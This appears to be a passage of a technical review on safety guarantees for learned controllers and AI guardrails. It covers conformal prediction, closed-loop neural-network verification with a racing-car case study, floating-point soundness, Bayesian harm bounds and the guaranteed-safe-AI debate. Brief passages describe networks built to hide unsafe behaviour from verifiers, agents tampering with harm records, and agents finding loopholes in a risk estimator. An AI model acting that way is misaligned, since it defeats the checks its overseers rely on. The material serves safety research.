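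The result holds for any sequence of data, but the system must receive the correct answer after each prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In each round, the system either makes a prediction and gets no feedback, or obtains the answer from an expert. Over 1,000 rounds, it uses the expert in about 100. The proof allows any data sequence, however unfavourable, but assumes it is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover, for example, pedestrians who react to what the car does.

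Neither guarantee covers any particular round. A rule that returns every possible answer nine times in a row and then an empty set has 90% long-run coverage on any data, but it gives no protection on every tenth decision. Adaptive methods are more sensible, but their theorems guarantee the same kind of average. A car that makes 1,000 forecasts on a journey can miss 100 of them and still meet a 90% target, even if those are the 100 in which somebody stepped into the road. The method enlarges its sets after a miss, but by then the car may have hit someone. Rahaman and colleagues prefer robust sets for this reason. The online method for tuning machines in the previous section has the same weakness.

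If exchangeability holds, ordinary conformal prediction gives a probability for each new case, but this probability is an average over all kinds of cases, and critical ones are usually rare and atypical. Calibrating only on dangerous situations, as Luo and colleagues do, is a better basis for a claim about them. This requires at least 99 recorded dangerous situations for a 1% miss rate and 999 for 0.1%, and they must be exchangeable with those the system will meet in use.

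## Verified neural controllers and the models they are verified against

Closed-loop verification relies on a description of the machine instead of the recorded data that conformal methods use. An engineer writes down this description, called a plant model, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that a neural network steering the plant never brings it to an unsafe state. "Closed-loop" means that the proof covers the network and the plant together, since each action changes what the network receives next. Such a proof typically has δ = 0 and covers every starting state in a stated set, up to a stated time, but it is about the model rather than the machine itself.

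### One step of a closed-loop proof

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, explain the basic method:

1. Take a set of states that the system may be in, usually a box with a range for each variable.
2. Compute limits on the network's outputs over the whole set.
3. Push the set and these limits through the plant model to get a new set that contains every possible next state.
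4. Check that the new set does not overlap the unsafe region, then repeat from there.

The successive sets form a "reachable tube". Each set may be larger than necessary, but it must include every state the system can reach in the model at that step. A verifier that follows this rule is sound, meaning that everything it declares safe is safe in the model it checks.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and must stay within 0.45 metres of the centre line. Let x be its distance in metres to the right of the line. The robot's network has two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs the sideways correction u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x). According to the plant model, the next position is x′ = x + 0.5u. The robot starts between x = −0.2 and x = 0.4.

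Over this range, the first neuron is between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so u is between −0.4 and 0.2. The next position is then at least −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 and at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Since 0.5 is over the limit, the check fails, although the robot would stay within the limit. The network's output is always −x, so the next position is 0.5x, between −0.1 and 0.2. The interval calculation combined the rightmost position with a correction to the right, which the network never makes from that position.

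The check passes if the verifier splits the range into six pieces of width 0.1 and bounds each one separately, since together they give a next position between −0.15 and 0.25. A check can therefore fail merely because the bounds were too loose. A verifier can also tighten the bounds by replacing plain ranges with straight-line bounds in x, which keep track of how u depends on x. α,β-CROWN, the tool in the tutorial, combines both techniques and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

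Suppose the robot is at 0.4 but its position sensor reads −0.2. The network outputs 0.2 and the robot moves to 0.5, past the limit. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the network's input is the robot's actual position.

A closed-loop proof needs the model to match reality in four respects:

- Dynamics: the real next state is in the set that the plant model gives.
- Sensors: in each state, the network receives the readings that the model gives for that state.
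- Initial states: the run begins inside the starting set.
- Arithmetic: the running program computes what the verifier took the network to compute.

### A racing car and its laser scanner

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around right-angle turns in a corridor, using only distances from a laser scanner. The scanner caused the mismatch between the model and the real car. The mismatch did not depend on the 2019 verification tools, which are long out of date.

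Under the theorem, a car that starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor does not come within 0.3 metres of a wall for seven seconds, which is enough time for one turn. The plant model was a standard one for vehicles with front steering, with constants fitted to the car, a fixed throttle and a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The group left out sideways slip because most verifiers could not handle the formula, and saw no significant loss of accuracy.

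The sensor model used only geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves the car at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ, so a wall 0.75 metres away gives a reading of 1.5 metres at 60 degrees. The model did not account for reflective surfaces, which can deflect a ray so that the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction.

A full laser scan has 1,081 rays. The verifier, Verisig, could handle about 40, and most of the controllers used 21. Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting range into slices of 0.5 centimetres, or smaller where the proof failed, and each slice took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. Only about a tenth of that time went into analysing the network, and the rest went into the plant and especially the laser model. A small uncertainty about the car's position can make it unclear which wall a ray hits, and each possibility needs its own proof.

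They then drove the car in a real corridor of the same dimensions. They ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. DDPG and TD3 in the table are reinforcement learning algorithms; TD3 is a refinement of DDPG designed to make training more stable.

| Controller (algorithm, neurons per layer, number) | Verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
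|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, no. 1 | Proved, 0.2 cm slices | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 2 | Proved, 0.2 cm slices | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| TD3, 64, no. 1 | Proved, 0.5 cm slices | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64, no. 2 | Proved, 0.5 cm slices | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64, no. 3 | Proved, 0.5 cm slices | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128, no. 1 | Proved, 0.5 cm slices | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128, no. 2 | Proved, 0.5 cm slices | 9/10 | 9/10 |
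| DDPG, 64, no. 3 | Not finished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 1 | Not finished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 2 | Not finished | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 3 | Not finished | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3, 128, no. 3 | Verifier crashed | 9/10 | 9/10 |

With the surfaces uncovered, two controllers with complete safety proofs hit a wall, one in all ten of its runs and the other in eight of ten. The other five verified controllers hit a wall once each. With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers still crashed in six of 70 runs, which the group attributes to laser faults that the covering didn't eliminate. These counts understate how often the car violated the proved property, which required 0.3 metres of clearance, because a run counted as safe if the car didn't touch a wall.

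To confirm the cause, the group reran the simulation with five random rays deleted around the turn. The first DDPG controller in the table was then safe in 24% of runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 controllers. The group also tried to train a controller that could cope with such faults, but failed. A corridor is a very simple environment, and a model of a whole society would leave far more room for omissions like this one.

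### What ten runs can show

With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). With the surfaces uncovered, the figures were 47 of 70 (67%) and 29 of 50 (58%). Because the unverified controllers did about as well as the verified ones in the covered runs, those runs don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance. They do support their other conclusion, that the laser model is fairly accurate when there are no reflections.

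The experiment also does not show that proofs are useless. The verifier crashed or ran out of time on the five unverified controllers without demonstrating a collision, so they may well have been safe in the model too. The experiment therefore did not compare controllers that are safe in the model with controllers known to be unsafe in it.

Ten runs are too few to estimate any one controller's crash rate precisely. A controller that completes all ten safely could crash in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. One crash in ten is compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so chance could easily explain the differences between 8, 9 and 10 safe runs. The two collapses are unlikely to be chance. If covering the surfaces made no difference, a split as uneven as nine safe runs against two would occur less than 1% of the time, and nine against none would be even rarer. The gap between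 67% and 58% is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because runs with the same controller tend to have the same outcome, so the comparison is effectively between seven controllers and five.

The training algorithm predicted safety in the uncovered corridor much better than the proof did. The six TD3 controllers were safe there in 54 of 60 runs, and the six DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Slice size may also have been a warning sign, since both verified controllers that collapsed had needed 0.2-centimetre slices. The group suggests that networks that need finer slices may be less robust to input disturbances. If so, the difficulty of the proof was more informative than its success, and a safety case could report it with no extra work. But both controllers were also trained with DDPG, so the data can't show whether slice size or the training algorithm explains the collapses.

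### Measuring the gap and widening the model

Every model is wrong to some degree, so engineers can measure the error and verify the controller against a model widened by that amount. In the corridor example, suppose the robot's real next position never differs from the prediction by more than 0.1 metres. The verifier then adds 0.1 on both sides, so the set from −0.15 to 0.25 becomes −0.25 to 0.35. This is still within 0.45, so the proof of that step holds despite the imperfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same kind of over-approximation for world models, but here the amount of widening is measured from data.

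Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, worked out how many measurements are needed to bound the gap between a robot and its model. They draw N random pairs of a state and a command, let the real robot carry out each command for one step of the model, and record how far it ends up from the model's prediction. If Λ is the largest of these distances, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new random pair has a gap of at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε.

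The proof uses the gap size that a random pair exceeds with probability ε. Λ is smaller than this only if all N measured gaps are, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. With 299 measurements, we can therefore be 95% confident that a random pair's gap exceeds Λ with probability at most 1%. The group applied the method to two hardware platforms, including a four-legged robot modeled as a unicycle. Controllers verified in simulation against the widened models then worked on the hardware without further tuning.

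The theorem assumes that the measurements are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which covers the states and commands that will occur in use. Akella and colleagues expect the way to construct such a distribution to differ from system to system, and they leave much of this critical step to future work. If the racing-car group had measured its gap only in the covered corridor, it would have found a small gap, and the widened model would still have been wrong once the covers were removed. The controller can also shift the distribution through its own actions, as with the car among pedestrians in the previous section. Finally, the method needs an independent way to measure the robot's true position.

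Like the δ in the SPICE theorem, ε applies to a single step. If ε is 1% and errors are independent, the chance that every gap stays within Λ over a seven-second run at ten steps a second (70 steps) is 49%. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 21,000 measurements.

Akella and colleagues test the controller in random simulations that add a disturbance drawn uniformly from the widened set at each step. This is a further problem because random disturbances largely cancel out, whereas a real error often keeps its direction, for example when one motor is slightly weak. If each step adds a random error of up to one centimetre to either side and nothing corrects it, the robot typically drifts about six centimetres in 100 steps, compared with a metre if the error is a constant one centimetre in the same direction. The widened model allows the constant error, but random simulation will practically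 never produce it. A verifier that propagates sets, as in the corridor example, covers both cases, so a safety case should use the measured gap with such a verifier.

### Later work on sensor errors and scale

A single error bound works badly for a laser scanner. A ray that should read 1.5 metres may register as the five-metre maximum, an error of 3.5 metres. If the model allowed that much error in every ray, nearly any scan could occur at any position, and hardly any controller would pass verification.

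Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore modelled where the reflections occur. From 115 recorded runs of the same racing car, they trained a network to predict which rays fail at each position, and their model sets those rays to the maximum range. They also trained a "denoiser" to restore a clean scan before the controller receives it. They then proved that one of the TD3 controllers, combined with the denoiser, gets the car safely round the turn if it starts within a 20-centimetre range and points exactly straight ahead. The proof took 8,236 slices, at an average of three hours each.

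This is real progress because the theorem now covers the kind of fault that caused the crashes, but it assumes that the learned noise model is right. The group used all 115 runs for training, leaving none for testing. Even on this data, the noise model in the proof predicted the complete set of failed rays for only 87% of scans. It also seems too optimistic. For four controllers without the denoiser, the real car was safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of runs, compared with 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% in simulation with the noise model. With ten real runs per controller, the first three differences could easily be due to chance, but a controller that is safe in 29% of runs would crash in all ten only about 3% of the time.

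That study did not test the denoiser on the real car, so the new theorem has not been checked under the conditions where the old one failed. Waite and colleagues also call all four controllers "pre-verified", although the 2019 verification never finished for two of them. Anyone who copied that description into a safety case would be claiming proofs for those two controllers that don't exist.

Another approach bounds the sensor error and assumes that it takes the worst value within those bounds at every moment. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within ten metres of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They proved that the aircraft is safe with bounds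 covering up to 99.68% of the errors in a set of test images, but with bounds covering 99.7%, the same controller could fail.

The margin is thus very thin, and the test images came from a flight simulator, so real images might produce larger errors. Even if they don't, 0.32% of errors fall outside the limits, so a run of a few hundred images could easily include one. A single error outside the limits is probably harmless, because the proof already covers runs in which every error is as large as the limits allow.

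The worst-case calculation finds dangers that testing misses. In a second study, Lin and colleagues simulated a rover navigating around obstacles in the dark and ran 10,000 random trials from each starting state. The trials missed many of the states from which an unlucky sequence of errors leads to a collision. Finding such states is the strongest reason to verify a controller even against a doubtful model, provided that the error limits are realistic.

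Verifiers have also become much faster. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduces a new verifier and tests it on 12 standard problems with two to 12 state variables. The verifier solved ten, including six of the eight in which the safety requirement holds, and most of these took seconds or less. None of the six tools compared could solve a quadrotor problem with 12 variables.

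In the formal definition of these verification problems, the next state is x + (F(x) + Bu(x) + e)·τ, where F describes the plant, u is the network, the matrix B turns the network's outputs into changes of state, τ is the time step and e is any disturbance from a given set. That set can include a measured gap between the model and the real plant. But the network receives the exact state x, so the problems contain no sensor model. The formula also replaces continuous motion with discrete steps, and Akinwande and colleagues note that results for one don't automatically hold for the other. Faster tools let engineers verify larger and more detailed models, but someone still has to show that the models are accurate.

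### Arithmetic and the deployed program

The model of the network can be wrong, just as the plant and sensor models can. Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after nearly every operation.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2^53 the whole numbers they can represent are two apart, and 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. The sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. A neural network adds up long lists of products in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

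Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to distinguish two properties. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and all the verifiers they tested lacked practical soundness. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help, because it would still analyse the exact network rather than the deployed one. Someone who designs a network maliciously can exploit this difference to hide unsafe behaviour from a verifier, so proofs about networks from untrusted sources need extra care.

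For networks trained in the ordinary way, the danger from rounding seems small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined certificates that no small change to an image can alter how a network classifies it. Rounding made some certificates false, but only for changes at least 70,000 times smaller than the sizes people normally test. At the normal sizes, a search through the certified test images of three models found no false certificate. A search can miss cases, and a controller's rounding errors, unlike a classifier's, feed back into later steps. Still, a controller with a clearance of 0.3 metres is far more likely to fail because of a lost laser ray than because of a rounding error.

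Unlike the other mismatches, rounding error has a size that follows from published rules for computer arithmetic. Murray calculates an upper limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs and issues a certificate only if the classification holds by at least that margin. This widens the model by a proved amount instead of a measured one. For handwritten digits, the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. For a harder set of colour photographs, it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% with additional high-precision runs. The method could certify nothing with 16-bit numbers. It also assumes standard rounding, which some specialised hardware doesn't follow. Many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic.

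The most direct solution is to verify the deployed code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can matter, using the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use as an activation function. In exact arithmetic the function always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. A proof that assumes the function never decreases would therefore be wrong about the program.

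Eight general-purpose software verifiers were tested on 912 small C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly and reached no verdict on the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool declared ten unsafe programs safe. One tool solved 80 of the 296 problems with networks trained for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft, and the other seven solved none.

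Until such tools improve, it is more practical to decide in advance exactly how the program will do its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier using bound propagation, the method in the corridor example, is practically sound if the program always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. A safety case that relies on this should specify the processor, software library, number format and number of inputs processed together. If the developer changes any of these, the proof may no longer apply to the program, even if the network's weights stay the same.

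## Bayesian guardrails and world models that must contain the truth

Closed-loop verification checks a controller against a single model, which an engineer has to get right in advance. A Bayesian guardrail checks each proposed action against a list of models. It weighs the models by how well they explain the data so far, and it blocks the action if any plausible model predicts too much harm. Nobody has to know which model is right, but the guarantee that Bengio and colleagues proved for such a guardrail requires the right one to be on the list.

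### How the harm bound works

Each model on the list, called a "theory", gives probabilities for everything the agent might observe and a probability of harm for every situation and proposed action. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes's rule as data arrive.

Bengio and colleagues compare the list of theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. A majority vote could go wrong, because the correct member may be in the minority. If the committee instead adopts its highest estimate of harm, that estimate is never lower than the correct member's. But on a long list, some theory will predict disaster from almost any action. The guardrail therefore has to drop theories that the data make implausible, without dropping the true one.

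To do this, it ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays in the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail takes the highest harm estimate in the set and blocks the action if that exceeds a threshold C. The theorem is:

**If the truth is one of the theories and α < δ · P(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the plausible set, at any time or for any action.**

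P(truth) is the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses the quantity 1/posterior(truth), which starts at 1/P(truth). If the true theory generates the data, this quantity does not rise on average from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth always stays above δ · P(truth). In that case, since α is smaller than δ · P(truth), the truth stays in the set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

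The proof uses realizability twice. The claim about averages holds because a theory on the list generates the data, and the starting value is finite only because that theory has a positive prior.

If realizability holds, the theorem is stronger than most of those in the previous sections. It covers all times at once and allows the data to depend on the agent's earlier actions, so it still applies when a controller changes its own data. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data in which the guardrail needs no α, but it applies only after some number of observations that the theorem gives no way to calculate. A user therefore can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

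With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Once one theory dominates, the guardrail can drop another only when the odds against it are more than about 20,000 to 1. With a richer list, α has to be far smaller. A common prior gives a weight of 2^(−100) to a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, roughly 12 characters of text. If that theory is true, α must be below 4 × 10^(−32).

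The user doesn't know which theory is true, so they don't know P(truth) and have to supply a lower bound on it. This is a known-constant assumption, much like the norm bound in SafeOpt. If the bound is too high, α is too large and the guarantee is void even though the true theory is on the list.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions had a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An action's reward was the number of these features it had, plus random noise. The 1,024 possible lists were the theories.

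If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The highest-reward actions were therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Each guardrail setting ran for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the harm estimates over the posterior and has no guarantee. With 1,024 theories, the theorem gives no guarantee for any δ once α exceeds about 0.001. A developer who raises α until the agent becomes useful may therefore lose the guarantee without noticing.

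The guardrail's estimates were also least reliable for dangerous actions. At large values of α, the estimate was at or above the true chance of harm much more often overall than the theorem requires, but it was usually too low for actions with a 50% true chance of harm. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions. A safety case that reports how often the estimate was high enough should therefore report that rate separately for dangerous actions.

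The threshold C applies to one action at a time, so the risk builds up over an episode, as it does with SPICE's per-step probability. When C was 10%, many agents died even though the guardrail used the true theory. With a 10% risk per action, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

In all these episodes, the truth was one of the 1,024 theories. The experiment therefore measures how much the guardrail reduces usefulness when realizability holds, but provides no evidence about what happens when realizability fails.

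### A rare context that no theory describes

Suppose a system recommends a drug, and harm means a severe reaction. The true chance of harm is 1% for most patients but 50% for the one in a thousand who have a rare condition, which is listed in their records. The guardrail has only three theories, which put the chance of harm at 1%, 10% or 50% for every patient, regardless of the condition. The theories start out equally likely, and the developer chooses a δ of 5% and sets α just below 0.05/3. The guardrail blocks the drug if its bound on the chance of harm is above 5%.

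At first all three theories are in the plausible set, so the bound is 50% and the guardrail blocks the drug for everyone. Suppose the data come from patients who receive the drug in a supervised trial. The 50% theory drops out after a handful of harmless outcomes. The 10% theory drops out after 43 harmless outcomes if there are no severe reactions, and each severe reaction raises the number needed by about 25. After 100 patients, there is a 90% chance that none of them has had the rare condition. By then the set usually contains only the 1% theory, and the guardrail allows the drug for everyone.

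| | Ordinary patient | Patient with the rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of harm | 1% | 50% |
| Bound at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Bound once the data settle the matter | 1% | 1% |
| The same, with the true theory added to the list | 1% | 50% |

For patients with the condition, the settled bound is too low by a factor of 50. Among a million patients, about 1,000 have the condition, and about 500 of those have a severe reaction. The bound was valid at the start and became false because the system learned. Lowering α to be more cautious barely helps, since dividing it by a million delays the removal of the 10% theory by only about 200 patients.

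More data don't help either. Anyone who tabulated reactions by condition would see the problem after a few cases, but the condition doesn't matter in any of the guardrail's theories, so it can only model those reactions as chance.

The last row of the table shows what would happen if realizability held. Suppose the set includes a fourth theory that gives the correct rates for both groups. Until a patient with the condition arrives, it makes the same predictions as the 1% theory, so the data can't distinguish them and both stay in the set. The guardrail then blocks the drug for the first such patient, before anyone has been hurt, which methods that learn about a danger only from accidents can't do.

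The same mechanism can make the guardrail far too cautious. A theory that the drug is dangerous for people with some harmless trait also stays in the set until there are data about such people. If the guardrail blocks the drug for them, those data are never collected. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to the agent.

### What convergence to the nearest theory saves

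When the truth is missing from the list, the posterior often still converges. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, it concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is an average over the data, so an error about one patient in a thousand adds very little to it. In the drug example, the divergence per patient is 0.0016 for the 1% theory, 0.072 for the 10% theory and 0.64 for the 50% theory. The 50% theory is the only one that never understates the danger, but it fits worst, with a divergence about 400 times that of the 1% theory.

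Convergence to the nearest theory keeps predictions of totals close to the truth. The 1% theory predicts 10,000 severe reactions per million patients, and the true number is about 10,490. An insurer who needs only the total could accept that error. But a guardrail has to decide about each patient, and convergence doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for individual patients.

The nearest theory also depends on the mix of patients. If a specialist clinic adopts the system and one in ten of its patients has the condition, the overall chance of harm rises to 5.9% and the 10% theory becomes the nearest. The bound is then five times too low for patients with the condition and ten times too high for everyone else. Because the guardrail's threshold is 5%, it now blocks the drug for everyone, including the 90% for whom it is reasonably safe.

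If two theories are equally near the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories biased by the same amount in opposite directions, where the posterior swings between the theories forever. Suppose the true chance of harm is 50%, the theories put it at 30% and 70%, and α is just below 0.025. Whenever harmless outcomes lead harmful ones by five or more, the 70% theory drops out and the bound falls to 30%. This is certain to happen again and again. The tosses here are independent, unlike the doubling runs of heads and tails in the first section.

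*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft critique of the harm bound, concludes that misspecification voids the guarantee entirely, with no gradual decline. That is slightly too strong, because the proof can tolerate small errors for a while. Suppose one theory on the list never understates the chance of harm, and never makes the observed data less probable than the truth does by more than a factor of e^ε per observation. The same inequality then shows that the bound holds for the first n observations if

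α < δ · P(that theory) · e^(−εn).

For example, if the true rate is 1% and the closest rate on the list that isn't too low is 1.1%, ε is about 0.001. After 1,000 observations, α has to be 2.7 times smaller than if the list contained the truth, which is manageable. After 10,000, it has to be more than 20,000 times smaller. A slightly wrong list therefore supports a useful guarantee only for a limited number of observations. In the drug example, only the 50% theory meets the conditions, and its ε is about 0.68. After 100 patients, α would have to be about 10^30 times smaller, so the tolerance is useless there.

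Another objection in the draft is that realizability is as hard to check as safety itself. Confirming that the list contains a correct account of everything relevant to harm would require the kind of trustworthy world model that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. This seems right for a system that operates in an open environment, but it is less convincing for a closed one. If a machine has eight valves and any of them may be stuck, an engineer can list all 256 combinations of stuck and working valves without first knowing which actions are safe.

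### From the theorem to a working guardrail

Even a complete list can contain theories that the data can't distinguish. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which H = 1 means harm has occurred and another in which it means somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data. With a small enough α, both stay in the set with high probability. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, the false records favour the theory about recording, and the theory about actual harm may drop out of the set. The guardrail therefore has to stop tampering before it happens even once.

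Exact posteriors are also intractable for any rich class of theories, and finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate both. The theorem doesn't cover the errors of such networks, and the researchers ask how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Even if the average error is small, the agent will tend to pick actions whose risk the network underestimates, as with the linear features earlier.

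### Partly specified theories

The partial hypotheses of Kosoy and Pathak, described in the first section, come from infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Realizability then requires only that the true distribution is in one of these sets.

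In the drug example, a partial hypothesis could be that the chance of harm is 1% for patients with no unusual condition, and that anything may happen to the others. This hypothesis is true, and someone could write it without knowing about the dangerous condition. For a patient who has that condition, the worst case it allows is certain harm, so a guardrail based on it would withhold the drug.

The hypothesis still has to be true. If its author didn't suspect that the condition mattered and classed it as ordinary, the guardrail would allow the drug and be wrong by a factor of 50 again. Leaving more open makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but the guardrail then blocks the drug for more patients. A hypothesis that allows any outcome for any patient is certainly true, but it would make the guardrail block every action. Infra-Bayesianism therefore lets a developer leave open what nobody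 knows, but the developer still has to know enough to rule some outcomes out correctly.

Kosoy and Pathak's guarantee also differs in kind because it limits the learner's total loss rather than the chance of harm from each action. Bengio and colleagues would like a harm bound that needs only partial theories, which they list as an open problem.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A Bayesian guardrail is one design in the family that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. Each design has a world model, a safety specification that describes acceptable effects mathematically, and a verifier that proves the system satisfies the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it does. Their definition also requires the one-sided form of realizability, in which the world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification, with over-approximation where feasible.

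"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and Level 1 has a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 2, machine learning generates causal models, which people can test by checking whether the system gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, experts have fully audited the models. At Level 4, the models are proven to be sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A learned Bayesian posterior belongs at Level 2, or at Level 4 if it passes further checks.

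Critics reply that this architecture doesn't do the hard part, which is showing that the world model matches the world well enough. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving only his own views, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather put that effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He has maintained a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but he thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

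Andrew Dickson made a similar case in an essay that Nora Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In his example, engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing. He adds that even a correct model needs detailed data about the starting conditions, and that guarantees about the physical world will cover short periods at best.

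Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal with Dalrymple, accepts that the guarantees are about a model. Her main reply is the first section's argument for over-approximation, that the model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. For the same reason, she adds, it needs only ranges for the starting conditions, not exact measurements. She proposes combining ordinary probabilities with sets of probabilities, as infra-Bayesianism does.

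This answers the demand for exactness, but it can be just as hard to judge whether a particular vague model is right. One of Ammann's own examples is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, an idea critics had mocked because it seemed to require simulating a human body. Ammann replies that one only has to check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, because the virus can't infect anyone if none of its proteins can bring about entry. The check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, as one expects of an over-approximation. But some viruses, such as herpesviruses, need several of their proteins acting together to enter a cell, and a check that considered each of these separately could pass a virus that infects people.

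Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, describes a different solution in a comment under Ammann's post. A board of experts would keep a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. This is much more plausible because the theorem is about a machine that people designed. Experts would still have to answer the biological question for each sequence, and the proof wouldn't cover their answers.

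Verifying over a short horizon is another way to limit the effect of model errors. In the design that Ammann describes, a simple backup controller stands by while an advanced one runs. The verifier needs to look only a couple of steps ahead, to confirm that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, so model errors have little time to accumulate. The guarantee still depends on the backup working and on knowing which states it can recover from. The SPICE shield also had a short horizon and a backup controller, and it still had violations in eight of ten environments.

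Ammann also relies on monitors that compare observations with the model and switch to a safer mode when the two don't match. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when the ball stops behaving as predicted. A commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee, which doesn't prove its own assumptions, so it makes sense to monitor them.

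The same commenter argues, more convincingly, that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they claim guarantees are feasible, but powerful near-future AI when they claim guarantees are important. Ammann does limit where the approach is feasible. She considers it suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She thinks many narrow applications could still add up to broad protection, above all by securing critical infrastructure. That may be so, but such protection makes the world around an AI system harder to damage without guaranteeing anything about the system itself when it talks to people.

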